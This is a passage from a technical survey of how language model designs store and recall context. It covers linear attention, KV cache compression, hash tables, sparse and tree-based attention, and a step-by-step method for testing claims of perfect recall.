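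Poor recall can have little effect on average loss, as Kimi Delta Attention shows. Its loss was 0.02 nats lower than softmax attention's on ordinary tokens and 0.12 nats higher on recall tokens. Because recall tokens are rare, its average loss over all tokens was slightly lower than softmax attention's. When the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back, its loss was 0.33 nats higher, so it gave the right token a probability about 1.4 times lower on average. These distant recall tokens make up 0.3% of the text. Closing the whole gap on them would lower the average loss by only about 0.001 nats, which is a weak training signal.

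Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a general result that helps explain this. Suppose the text before any given point carries at most I bits of information about everything after it. A predictor that starts reading at that point lacks those I bits. Over the next ℓ tokens, the missing information can cost it at most I bits in total, or I/ℓ bits per token on average. If the statistics of the text do not change over time, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens is therefore at most

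I/ℓ

bits per token worse than the best predictor that sees everything.

If I is 1,000 bits, for example, a predictor with a window of 10,000 tokens comes within 0.1 bits per token of the best possible average. The theorem doesn't cover individual questions. A model that has forgotten a ten-digit phone number and guesses each digit incurs about 33 bits of loss when someone asks for it. That raises the average over a 10,000-token text by 0.003 bits per token, but the user still gets the wrong number.

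Question-answering tests can hide the same weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto took a set of trivia questions and replaced the answer in each supporting document with random words, which a model could get only from the document. Given the original question, softmax attention and Kimi Delta Attention scored about the same, producing the random words 16.4% and 14.4% of the time. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the replaced answer in the document, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. Both models had kept more than their scores on the original questions suggested, and softmax attention had a clearer advantage.

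### Sliding windows against converted models

Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sliding-window beats linear attention* that some popular benchmarks require little memory. They took existing transformers with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and, without retraining them, let each token attend only to the first four tokens of the text, which transformers need to work properly, and the 60 most recent. On six tests of knowledge and common sense, the restricted models kept 99.0% of the original average score. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, which require a model to write out and reuse intermediate steps, the same restriction reduced one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 75.6% to zero.

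A high score on the six short tests is therefore no evidence of a good memory. Developers often use such tests to judge retrofitted models, which are transformers briefly retrained after their attention layers were replaced with linear attention. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared several of these models with the simple window on tasks that need memory.

In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to find a single needle in 4,096 tokens. It succeeded 99.8% of the time with full attention and 19.6% with a window of 256 tokens. A retrofitted version called LoLCATs, which adds a linear-attention state to a window of the same size, succeeded 2.2% of the time. Since LoLCATs had more memory than the window alone, a lack of storage cannot explain its lower score. Its retraining used only 40 million tokens, which may not have been enough to teach the model to use the added state.

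A window does not solve the recall problem. On the *RULER* tasks, with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 98.6% with full attention, 22.7% with a window of 512 tokens and 10.9% after conversion to a design based on RWKV-7. In another comparison the converted model scored higher than the window. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, a converted 32-billion-parameter model scored 27.3%, against 17.4% for the window.

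The paper's title is broader than its experiments support. The experiments tested converted transformers, many of which received little retraining. Linear-attention models trained from scratch might do better. In the paper's measurements, a 512-token window also used more memory than the linear-attention state, so the comparison at that size favours the window.

### Small tests of state size

In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Zhang (2026) tested how large a state gated linear attention needs for 90% accuracy on 8, 16 or 24 pairs. Zhang varied one dimension of the state and trained five models at each size that differed only in their random starting points.

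| Pairs to recall | State dimension needed (median) | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32 to 128 |

The required state size rose with the number of pairs, as it should if the state limits recall. But the best run needed only a quarter of the state that the worst run needed for the same task, and that difference can only come from training. Zhang also found that plain linear attention could not handle 16 or 24 pairs at any size tested, although it was among the best designs in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. Differences in the surrounding layers or the training recipe probably explain the conflicting results. Okpekpe and Orvieto, whom Zhang cites, had earlier found that the learning rate alone strongly affects recall in recurrent models.

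A second experiment by Zhang suggests that trained models do not pack their memory tightly. A looped transformer had to follow several chains of pointers at once. It could reread the input but could store its progress only in a small number of slots. Each chain's position took 4 bits, far less than a slot can hold, so several positions would have fitted in one slot. The models failed to store them that way, and average accuracy was 4% when there were fewer slots than chains.

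Zhou reports that models on a similar task used far less than 0.1% of the theoretical bound. The test was too small to produce a much higher figure, so this is not strong evidence that training wastes the state. The gated linear attention model had 65,536 bits of state, so its bound was about 18,700 pairs at 10% error. Zhou's sequences had 32 or 64 tokens, and each pair took at least three, so they could hold at most 10 or 20 pairs. A model that recalled every pair would have reached 0.05% of the bound at 32 tokens and 0.11% at 64. The 2% from Lindqvist and Orvieto is a better estimate because they kept adding pairs until recall declined.

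In Zhou's experiments, the gated linear attention model recalled nine pairs from a 32-token sequence but only four from a 64-token sequence, with a state of the same size. A state that can hold nine pairs has room for four, so lack of room doesn't explain the drop, although Zhou suggests that the fixed state was becoming the bottleneck. The longer sequence must have made it harder for the model to learn which tokens to keep or how to find them again.

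### Too little state or too little training

The clearest evidence that state size matters is that layers consistently recalled about one pair per 32 to 36 numbers in the state. This ratio held over a wide range of parameter counts and correctly predicted the approximate capacity of a much larger layer. The clearest evidence that training matters is that DeltaNet's copying score on 4,096 tokens rose from about 50% to 99.8% with no change in state size. The results are compatible because the ratio measures what a layer can recall after training for recall, while the initial score of about 50% reflects what a model learns from ordinary text.

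But copy training damaged the language model, so it doesn't show whether a useful model can also have good recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by changing the last fifth of normal training in two ways. They repeated some passages later in the same text, which raised the share of recall tokens from 1.7% to 2.9%. They also weighted tokens up to five times as heavily as usual if the model predicted them much better with a long context than with a short one.

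Together, both changes raised the four linear-attention models' average accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points. Their loss on distant recall tokens fell to the level of a softmax model with standard training. Average perplexity on two text-prediction tests rose by 2.0, which is much less damage than copy training did. A Kimi Delta Attention model trained this way from the start reached 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of standard softmax attention.

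The comparison is less favourable to the fixed-state model when both models get the same training. With the two changes in the last fifth of training, softmax attention rose from 52.1% to 65.4%, and Kimi Delta Attention, the fixed-state model, from 21.0% to 39.1%. The gap between them on this test shrank only from 31 points to 26.

A lack of bits cannot explain the remaining gap. The documents averaged between 1,300 and 2,300 tokens, and the state across all 20 layers holds 2.6 million numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is enough for about 2.8 million random tokens. The gap probably comes from the design, including crosstalk and the difficulty of deciding what to store before the question arrives. Longer training might reduce it further, since these models were trained on only 15 billion tokens.

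Training can therefore explain many of the failures on short texts, but it cannot make recall independent of state size. At 36 numbers per pair, a model would need a state of at least 36 million numbers to recall a million pairs, or about 275 layers of the size that Lindqvist and Orvieto used. A design that stored information fifty times more densely would be close to the theoretical limit, but would still need a larger state for each additional pair.

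## Keeping all the input: growing memory at low cost per step

A short program can recall every pair it reads while doing about the same amount of work for each one. It uses a hash table, a row of numbered slots and a formula, called the hash function, that turns any key into a slot number. When the pair K 7 arrives, the program computes the slot number for K and stores the pair there, or in the next free slot if that one is taken. To look up K, the program computes the same number, searches from that slot until it finds K, and returns 7. If the hash function spreads the keys evenly and half the slots are empty, finding a stored key means checking one and a half slots on average, whether the table contains a hundred pairs or a billion.

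The table must grow as pairs are added. Whenever it becomes half full, the program creates a table twice as large and moves every pair into it. Each resize is slow, but resizes become increasingly rare, and over the whole input the program moves each pair fewer than two times on average. Total time and memory therefore both grow in proportion to the input. With 64-bit keys and 16-bit values, a billion pairs take up 10 GB, and the table takes up between 20 and 40 GB because of its empty slots.

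A developer who claims perfect recall with constant computation per token may therefore be right, provided that the memory grows. In Zhou's triangle, the hash table has efficiency and strong recall but not compactness.

The work per pair is constant when counted in operations, but it grows with the logarithm of the input when counted in bits. A table with a billion slots needs 30-bit slot numbers, and one with a trillion slots needs 40-bit numbers. The keys also get longer, because there are only so many short strings. No design can avoid this growth, because a question that picks out one of n items must contain about log₂ n bits. Programmers usually ignore it, because a 64-bit processor can handle the slot numbers of any table that anyone could build in one operation.

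The search time is also only an average. Someone who knew the hash function could choose keys that all lead to the same slot, and each search would then have to check them one by one. Programs guard against this by picking the hash function at random when they start.

### Keys that match only roughly

A hash table finds an entry only if the query matches its key exactly. Suppose a text says that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, and a user later asks which room the notebook is in. The question and the sentence share a few words, but a hash function sends even nearly identical strings to unrelated slots. Attention can connect them because it compares vectors, and a trained model gives related phrases similar vectors.

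Finding the most similar of n vectors is harder than finding an identical key. The simplest method compares the query with all n vectors, and faster exact methods lose most of their advantage when the vectors have many dimensions. Approximate methods such as locality-sensitive hashing are faster. Locality-sensitive hashing uses functions that tend to send similar vectors to the same slot, so a search examines only a few slots. The work still grows with n, but more slowly, and the search sometimes misses the best match. Language models need to search by similarity, and most designs that keep their whole input differ mainly in how they do this search.

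### How much memory attention needs

One way to save memory would be to compute attention's output without storing all the keys and values. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can do this for arbitrary inputs. An algorithm that reads n keys and values of d numbers each, and then computes the attention output for a new query correctly with probability at least 9/10, needs memory of at least a constant times

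n × d

bits. The theorem requires d to be at least a constant multiple of log n. It also covers approximate answers, as long as every number in the output is within a fixed percentage of the correct value.

The proof uses attention to play the INDEX game. Alice has a table of n × d bits. Both players know in advance a list of n keys, any two of which are nearly orthogonal. Alice feeds the algorithm these keys, with the rows of her table as the values, and sends Bob the algorithm's memory. To read row i, Bob uses the i-th key, multiplied by about 2.5 ln n, as his query. The exponential in softmax then gives the matching row at least n² times the weight of any other row, so the other rows together get at most about 1/n of its weight. With a thousand rows, each number in the output is above 0.998 if the corresponding bit is 1 and below 0.002 if it is 0. Bob can read any bit this way, so the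 memory must have room for all n × d bits.

The condition on d comes from the list of keys. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, n nearly orthogonal keys fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log n. With fewer dimensions, the keys are too similar for attention to single one out. The memory requirement then levels off at about d × e^d instead of growing with n, and Haris and Onak show that an existing compression method, SubGen, reaches this limit. This does not contradict the proof about recall, because the model saves memory only by losing the ability to tell its entries apart.

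The theorem gives a rate of growth but little information about the size of any particular cache. To construct the keys, Haris and Onak use a version of the lemma that requires about 1,333 × ln n dimensions at the stated settings. That is more than 9,000 dimensions for a thousand tokens, while attention heads in real models often have 128. Far fewer dimensions would probably be enough, but the paper gives no figure for real heads.

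The theorem also concerns arbitrary keys and values, whereas a language model computes its cache from text. A system that stored only the tokens and recomputed the cache would therefore be subject only to the lower bound from the recall proof, which is far smaller but still grows in proportion to n.

Haris and Onak also found that sparsity alone does not allow a smaller cache. Attention is sparse when each query gives nearly all its weight to a few tokens, and developers often cite this as the reason they can shrink the cache. In the INDEX construction, each query gives nearly all its weight to a single token, but the algorithm still has to store everything because the next query could select any token.

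### When discarding entries works

In practice, many systems discard part of the KV cache and still perform well. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, worked out when this is possible. In their analysis, a compressor replaces the cache with at most K key-value pairs, which may have different weights. The error is the average squared difference between the attention outputs before and after compression, over later queries. They studied the minimax risk, which is the smallest error that any compressor can achieve on its worst input.

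How well a compressed cache preserves details depends on what information the compressor has about future queries. If it has none, and attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens, no method can guarantee a better error rate than random sampling, however repetitive the cache is. Random sampling preserves details poorly. If a system keeps 5,000 of 100,000 entries at random, each entry has a 5% chance of being kept.

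A compressor can do much better if it is given the probability of each query. If a cache contains many nearly identical filler tokens and a few distinctive ones, and most queries target the distinctive ones, the compressor can keep those and represent the filler with a handful of weighted entries. But this information helps little when all the tokens differ and each is equally likely to be queried, which is the case that perfect recall has to cover.

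The result is about guarantees over a whole class of inputs, so a method without access to the queries can still beat random sampling on a particular text. Most practical methods predict which entries later queries will use, for instance by keeping those that have received a lot of attention so far, and these predictions are often good.

*Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) shows the limits of compressing the cache. On *RULER* texts of 4,000 tokens, an open 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 96.5 with its full cache. With the compression method KVzip+, it scored 96.0 with a fifth of the entries, 93.0 with a tenth and 58.6 with a twentieth. The paper's own method, Attic, did better at the smallest sizes but still scored below the full cache. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 87.8 with the full cache. With a twentieth of the cache, it scored 69.8 using Attic and 50.6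 using KVzip+. A Llama model's score at 64,000 tokens fell from 83.8 to 62.8.

A measurement on novels suggests why it is hard to choose in advance which entries to keep. In *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, a paper from the AI company Zyphra, Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026) recorded which cache entries each query relied on in passages of about 260,000 tokens. They defined these as the smallest set that received a given share of the query's attention. Each query relied on a small part of the cache, but the part varied between queries, and the combined set grew towards the whole cache over more queries. They concluded that a model should keep every entry and read only a few at a time.

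### Lower bounds on time

Other theorems limit how fast anyone can compute attention. They are easy to confuse with the memory bound, but they rest on unproven assumptions, one of which has turned out to be false.

The assumptions concern two problems. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets every condition in a list. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps, and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is that no method is substantially faster when each condition can involve enough variables. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether any two of N lists of zeros and ones have a dot product of zero. Checking every pair takes about N² comparisons, and the orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm can lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount when the lists are somewhat longer than log N.

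Ryan Williams connected the two in 2005. He split the n variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings, and wrote each setting as a list with one entry per condition, 0 if the setting already meets the condition and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, have a dot product of zero exactly when together they meet every condition. An algorithm that solved the orthogonal vectors problem in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. So if the hypothesis is true, the conjecture is true too.

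Keles and colleagues (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, used this chain to show that computing attention takes quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, applied similar reasoning to a task rather than to attention itself, arguing that no model running in substantially less than quadratic time can always find the most similar pair in a collection of documents. Their argument can assume either the same hypothesis or the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

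In October 2026, an AI system at OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. This hypothesis about satisfiability is weaker than the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting it also refutes the strong version. Theorems that relied on either hypothesis no longer have that support.

Williams showed that the hypothesis implies the orthogonal vectors conjecture, but the conjecture could still be true if the hypothesis is false. Bounds on attention proved by reduction from orthogonal vectors can therefore assume the conjecture instead, though there is now less reason to believe it. Anyone who cites a quadratic time bound for attention should say that it depends on this conjecture.

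Haris and Onak proved one time bound without any such assumption. It applies to algorithms whose choice of query-key comparisons doesn't depend on the data, as in models with a fixed attention pattern. In the worst case, such an algorithm needs time proportional to n × d for the last token alone. The bound does not cover algorithms that use the keys they have already read to select which to read next.

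None of this affects the limit on recall. The memory bounds are on the number of bits stored, so fast algorithms for every problem in this section would not change them. The time bounds would not rule out perfect recall even if the conjecture were proved, because a hash table returns exact keys without computing attention.

### Hybrids

Hybrids are the most common compromise in current models. *Tandem* (2026), a study of how to run such models on phones, reports that the 24 recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-4B use 50.25 MiB of memory at any context length, while its eight attention layers add 32 KiB per token. After a million tokens, the attention layers use about 30.5 GiB, roughly 600 times as much as the recurrent layers.

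If all 32 layers used the same kind of attention, the cache would be four times as large. A hybrid therefore saves a constant factor in memory and time, but both still grow with text length as they would in a full-attention model. A quarter of the layers still compare each new token with every earlier one, so for long enough texts those layers account for nearly all the computation. Moonshot's Kimi models with full-attention layers scale the same way.

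The two kinds of memory also behave differently when a system reuses computation from an earlier prompt. Suppose two prompts share their first 350 tokens. The attention cache has a separate entry for each token, so the system can keep the first 350 entries and drop the rest. The recurrent state has already mixed in the earlier prompt's later tokens, and they can't be removed. According to *Tandem*, the system must go back to a saved copy of the state, and if the latest usable copy was saved at token 300, it must reprocess 50 tokens.

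*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, gives the usual reason for the attention layers. It describes the recurrent state as a lossy summary, good enough for most language modelling but useless for fetching an exact token from 400,000 positions back. It says the attention layers can retrieve any past token exactly.

That last statement is true of what those layers store, but not always of what they retrieve. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) hid a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the length used in pretraining. A model with full attention in every layer found it only 49.7% of the time on average, and a hybrid with three less compute-intensive layers for each attention layer found it 58.2% of the time, although both had the number in their caches. One likely cause is that attention layers often encode positions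 in a way that works poorly beyond the training length. *What Broke & Why* describes a correction called YaRN. Developers of hybrids apply it only to the attention layers, since the recurrent layers have no such encoding.

The same paper reports a result that could be mistaken for a counterexample to the memory limit. A model whose layers can access only the last 256 tokens found the number 14.3% of the time. Adding a component that copies earlier text raised this to 99.4%. Windows of 256 tokens would need about 250 layers to carry information across 64,000 tokens, far more than a model of this kind has. The copying component must therefore read from some other store, which is part of the state. Measuring the model's memory use would require measuring that store as well as the window.

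### Reading only a few entries

Sparse attention keeps the full cache but reads only part of it for each token. Common versions now use a small additional network, the indexer, to score every stored entry against the current query. Full attention then uses only the highest-scoring entries. MiniMax Sparse Attention, for example, selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens. Because the number of selected tokens is fixed, the full attention step takes the same amount of compute per token at any context length.

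The indexer, however, still has to score every entry in the cache. Each score takes little compute, but the compute per token grows in proportion to the length of the text. Lufkin and colleagues cite measurements in which indexing took 60% to 90% of the time in these layers at close to a million tokens. This kind of sparse attention is faster than ordinary attention by a constant factor, and it saves no memory.

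Their own design, Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, avoids the full scan with a tree. It divides the cache into chunks of, say, four consecutive keys, summarises each chunk, then summarises each group of four summaries, and so on up the tree. For each query, the model starts with the summaries at the top, selects the most promising ones and searches only the parts of the text beneath them.

With six levels of this kind, each top summary covers 4⁶ = 4,096 keys, so a million tokens have about 244 top summaries. If the model picks ten summaries at each level for a query, it scores those 244, then 40 at each of the next five levels, and finally reads 40 keys, for a total of 484 entries instead of a million. Longer texts need more levels, because otherwise the number of top summaries would grow in proportion to the text's length.

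Everything depends on the quality of the summaries. A summary has to predict how much attention its chunk would receive from a query q, which on a logarithmic scale is

F(q) = log Σ exp(q · k_j / √d)

with the sum taken over the keys in the chunk. The design computes F exactly for a few reference queries, which it learns in training. Around each of them it approximates F by a straight line (in many dimensions, a flat surface) that touches the true curve at that point. For a new query, the estimate is the highest of these lines.

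A chunk with two one-dimensional keys, 1 and −1, shows how the method works and how it can fail. For the query 5, the exponentials sum to e⁵ + e⁻⁵, or about 148. A single reference query at 0 gives a horizontal line and an estimate of 2, so the search would probably skip the chunk even though one of its keys matches the query very well. Adding a second reference query at 3 raises the estimate to 147. Because F curves upwards, these lines always lie on or below it, so a poor summary makes a chunk look less relevant than it is, and the search can miss a needle in it.

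Lufkin and colleagues fitted their tree to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a hybrid with ten full-attention layers. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained only the 81,920 numbers in the reference queries, using a billion tokens. A six-level tree scored 93.3% on the *RULER* tasks, compared with 96.0% for full attention, while reading between 1% and 6% of the cache. On mathematics, coding and other long-text tests, the differences were within the noise. MiniMax's method, which they trained on the same model with 40 times as much data, was clearly worse at retrieval. On LongBench v2, which asks questions about long documents, it scored 12.7 percentage points lower than the six-level tree, although both read about 1% of the text.

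A Nemotron model that has no explicit encoding of position lost more accuracy on retrieval. The researchers also found that *RULER* is an easy case for sparse reading. At about 64,000 tokens, 90% of a head's attention fell on 2.3% of the chunks in *RULER*, compared with 11.7% in a test of software repairs and 15.0% in novels. Synthetic tests with a lot of meaningless filler thus make skipping most of the text look easier than it often is.

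The tree also makes the memory larger. The design stores a separate summary for each reference query, and the six-level tree uses 16 reference queries. This works out to 16 × (1/4 + 1/16 + … + 1/4,096), or about 5.3, extra summary vectors per token, on top of the one key and one value already in the cache. A smaller tree with one reference query, chunks of eight and two levels adds only 0.14 per token.

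The paper's largest speed figures come from a calculation. It predicts that the smaller kind of tree becomes faster than full attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax's method at about 480,000. At a billion tokens, the tree would be roughly 400 times as fast as full attention. Lufkin and colleagues state that they tested answer quality only up to 256,000 tokens.

Quality can also be expected to fall as the tree gets deeper. At each level, the search keeps the smallest set of summaries that covers a share p of the estimated attention, so after L levels it may have kept as little as p^L. The billion-token prediction is for p = 0.75 and a five-level tree, which gives 24%. The accuracy tests with the same p used two levels, which gives 56%. In a test with a six-level tree and p = 0.7, which gives 12%, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 93.1% to 44.0%. Raising p for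 deeper trees would prevent this, but if p gets too close to 1, the search has to read nearly everything and computation becomes quadratic again. Whether some value of p avoids both problems depends on how attention spreads in texts of hundreds of millions of tokens, which nobody has measured.

Lufkin and colleagues write that retrieving arbitrary tokens from a random sequence would require full quadratic attention. This may be true of search by similarity, but a hash table can retrieve them in constant expected time when the question contains the exact key. A model that combined the two kinds of lookup could recall names, numbers and quotations exactly with little computation, and search by similarity for the rest.

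Tests at these lengths can also run out of distinct text. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), which presents another sparse design, reports *RULER* results at very long lengths and notes that one question-answering task runs out of distractor paragraphs from about 524,000 tokens on, so the same paragraphs repeat. Repeated text is compressible, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of memory than the length suggests.

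### Stores that grow too slowly

A model can return any part of an incompressible input only if its state grows in proportion to the input. In several recent designs the state grows more slowly, so they cannot have perfect recall over unbounded context.

*Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) builds on a method that keeps several recurrent states instead of one. Each state summarises a stretch of text, with short stretches near the current token and longer ones further back. After 13 tokens, there might be three states, covering 8, 4 and 1 tokens. The number of states grows with the logarithm of the length, to about 20 for a million tokens and 30 for a billion. At a billion tokens, the oldest state may cover half a billion, but it is the same size as the state that covers one. This should help with recent details, but the memory still grows more slowly than the input, so Wen and colleagues'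 theorem about such states fully applies.

*MARCH* (2026) saves copies of a recurrent state as the model reads and later selects among them by content. If such a model saves a copy at regular intervals, its memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the counting argument no longer rules out perfect recall. But each copy is still a matrix with crosstalk, and the model can recover an item only if it is still in the state when the next copy is saved. Saving copies more often reduces the damage but uses more memory. A 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 numbers, while a key and a value of length 128 have 256 in total. A model that saved a copy every 64 tokens would therefore use as much memory as an ordinary KV cache of the same dimensions, which stores every token separately.

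### A hash table of fixed size

Direct access attention, the design that Dennis and colleagues compared with linear attention and a state-space model, applies the idea of a hash table to a neural network. Each attention head turns a key into 12 numbers and uses only their signs. The signs form one of 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, each the address of one cell in a table. The head adds the key's value to the cell at that address. When a query produces the same signs, the head reads the same cell without comparing the query with anything else.

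The signs change abruptly, so ordinary training cannot adjust them. Dennis and colleagues therefore trained a smooth version in which each token writes a little to every cell. Once the model had begun to answer correctly, they added a penalty that pushes each address towards a single cell. They waited because an address that settles too early settles on an arbitrary cell. Replacing the smooth version with the direct lookup after training did not change accuracy.

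The results were striking. With 8 to 512 pairs, the model answered every question correctly to three decimal places. Reading took 1,694 operations per token at any length, compared with about 2.1 million for softmax attention in the longest test, which had 1,104 tokens. (Training remains quadratic, and in one measurement a training step took about five times as long as with softmax attention.)

With 22 heads, the table has 90,112 cells however long the text is, so the model has a fixed state and the proof applies to it. When several keys lead to the same cell, the head returns the average of their values. If v₁ = (4, 7) and v₂ = (3, 5) share a cell, looking up either key returns (3.5, 6), and the original values can't be recovered from that cell. An ordinary hash table avoids this by storing the keys as well and by growing.

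The tests could not have shown this limit. They used only 512 different items, so no text could contain more than 512 different keys, and a plain list with one 9-bit entry per item, 4,608 bits in total, would have been enough to answer every question. The fixed table was also larger than the cache it replaced at every length tested. It holds about 2.97 million numbers, counting one tally per cell. A softmax cache with the same dimensions grows by 968 numbers per token, so it reaches that size only after 3,072 tokens, nearly three times the length of the longest test.

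The trained model also separated its pairs less cleanly than the number of cells suggests. With 128 pairs, it used only 59 of the 4,096 cells in each head, so many pairs must have shared a cell within a head, and the model must have combined several heads to tell them apart. It may therefore run into collisions well before it has 90,112 pairs to store. The design shows that a model can learn a lookup that takes very little compute. To recall an unlimited input, it would need a growing table and longer addresses to match.

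### Reading the input again

Storing the input as text takes the least memory. A million tokens at 16 bits each take up 2 MB, compared with about 30.5 GiB for the attention cache of Qwen3.5-4B. A fixed-state model can reread the stored text after it has received the question, and a small state is then enough.

Each question requires a full pass over the text, so the time to answer it grows with n, even though the time to read each token does not. This is worthwhile for one question about a long document, but if a model has to look something up at every step of a long task, the total time becomes quadratic, as with ordinary attention. The method in *Just read twice* is somewhere in between, because it repeats the prompt a fixed number of times instead of rereading it for every question.

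Rereading also does not guarantee that the model will find the information it needs. The Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues tested received the name before the phone book and still failed to retrieve the number from long lists. A program that searches for an exact string does not have this problem, which is one reason to give a model a search tool instead of a second reading.

The table compares these designs for an input of n tokens. The last column assumes that the details are incompressible and that the question comes after the text.

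| Design | Memory | Cost per step | What it can return exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash table that grows | grows as n | constant on average, counting an address as one operation | any item, if the question contains its exact key |
| Full attention | grows as n | grows as n | any token in principle; in practice often fails beyond the training length |
| Hybrid with full-attention layers | grows as n, in some layers only | grows as n, in some layers only | as for full attention |
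| Sparse attention with an indexer that scans every key | grows as n | grows as n, with a small constant | any token that the indexer selects |
| Zyphra's tree | grows as n, plus the summaries | grows more slowly than n, according to a calculation | any token that the search reaches; tested up to 256,000 tokens |
| KV cache cut to a twentieth | grows as n/20 | grows as n/20 | only what the remaining entries preserve |
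| Log-linear attention | grows as log n | grows as log n | a shrinking share of the input |
| Direct access attention | constant | constant | a limited number of items; tested up to 512 pairs |
| Fixed-state model that rereads the text | grows as n, at about 16 bits per token | constant while reading, n for each answer | the requested item, if the model recognises it |

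## Checking a claim of perfect recall, step by step

The five steps in checking a claim of perfect recall are to restate the claim precisely, find every place where memory can grow, compare the size of the declared state with the amount of information to be recalled, look for a test that could have exposed a failure, and give a verdict. The first three need only the developer's documents and some arithmetic, and they are often enough to reach a verdict without running a model.

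### Restate the claim

A checkable claim has this form: after reading any input of up to N tokens of a stated kind, the system returns any requested item exactly, in at least a stated share of cases, using a stated amount of memory and of computation per token. Advertising usually omits several of these details. A context window of 4 million tokens means that the model accepts inputs up to that length, but does not guarantee that it can return any part of them. "Infinite context" often means only that the software never runs out of memory, which is true of every fixed-state model, even one that retains nothing from its input.

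The reader can ask the developer for the missing details, because a critic who assumes the most extreme reading ends up refuting a claim that nobody made. The most important detail is the value of N. If the claim covers inputs of any length, the proof may be enough to reject it. If the developer names a maximum length, the reader also needs to know the size of the state.

### Find every place where memory can grow

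The obvious places to check for stored context are the KV cache and any index built over it. It is easier to miss saved copies of a recurrent state, notes the model writes while reading, a search tool, and the original text, which the surrounding software may keep for the whole conversation.

Hardware readings of memory use can miss growth in what a model stores. Software often reserves a large block of memory when it starts, so memory use looks constant while the block fills up. It may also move old entries to disk, which a reading of the graphics processor's memory won't include.

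A cleaner method is to run the game of Alice and Bob as an experiment. The model reads the text on one machine. The tester then saves to a file everything the model needs to continue, and copies the file to a second machine that has the weights but neither the text nor a network connection. The model answers the questions on that second machine. The file's size, after compression to remove unused space, is a fair measure of the size of the state. If it stays below a fixed limit for every text length, the model has a fixed state.

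Nobody can do this through a commercial API, the interface customers use to send requests to a company's model. The sample code in Subquadratic's *Efficiency is Intelligence*, a product page for a long-context model called Savant, sends an entire software repository and a question about it in one request. The software receiving the request gets the question before the model reads anything, so it could in principle search the text for the answer. Counting correct replies doesn't show an outside tester what the system stored to produce them.

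### Compare the state with the information to be recalled

Let B be the number of bits in the declared state and H the number of bits the system must be able to return. For random data, H is the number of items times the bits per item. Perfect recall is impossible if H is larger than B. Otherwise, the proof doesn't apply, and only a test can show whether the model succeeds.

This comparison shows why retrieving a single planted fact is weak evidence of perfect recall. For the seven-digit number in a typical needle test, H is only about 23 bits, however long the text is. Some tests instead use a UUID, a 32-digit hexadecimal identifier that contains at most 128 bits. The state in the earlier worked example, about 25 million bits, has room for 196,608 UUIDs, so storing one uses almost none of it.

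### Design a test that can expose failure

In a useful test, H grows with the input. The tester fills the text with random key-value pairs generated after the developer has fixed the model, so the model can't get the values from its weights or by guessing. The tester asks about randomly chosen pairs only after the model has read the text. Before each question, the tester restores the saved state, because earlier questions could damage the memory or repeat part of its contents. An answer is correct only if it is exactly the stored value.

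The test should include some questions about keys that never appeared. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) includes needle tests in which the needle may not exist. A memory that returns its closest match, like the sliding window in the small example, will answer such a question wrongly instead of reporting that the key is missing.

Evaluators should run the same test on a full-attention transformer as a control. If the transformer also fails, the questions may be badly worded or the text may be far longer than those used in training.

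The lengths have to fall on both sides of the ceiling. For the 25-million-bit state and values from a vocabulary of 32,000, Fano's inequality gives these limits:

| Random values in the input | Highest accuracy the state allows |
|---|---|
| 800,000 | 100% |
| 1,600,000 | 100% |
| 1,700,000 | 99.3% |
| 3,400,000 | 56% |
| 6,800,000 | 31% |

A fixed-state model could still answer nearly every question just above the ceiling, so the test should go to at least twice the ceiling. With 3.4 million values, a model with the declared state would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering 50 randomly chosen questions correctly, while a model with a growing memory could do so easily. Fifty questions are therefore enough to expose a hidden store, but the text has to be very long. Testing a small version of the same design takes much less text. Larson's model, with 262,144 bits of state,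 would reach its ceiling at about 17,500 such values.

Copying is an even sharper test. By the copying theorem, a model with B bits of state copies H random bits exactly with probability at most

2^(B−H).

If the text contains 30 more bits than the declared state, which is about two extra tokens, a system with only that state has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of copying the text exactly. One exact copy at that length is therefore strong evidence that the system has memory its developer did not declare, provided the text was really random.

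The tester should also record memory use and time per token, including the time to answer, at every input length. If memory grows in proportion to the input, that explains how the system can succeed above the supposed ceiling. The timings show whether the computation per token is constant.

### How many trials are enough

If a model answers k independent questions without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/k, at 95% confidence. A model with error rate e has a (1 − e)^k chance of making no errors, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/k, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

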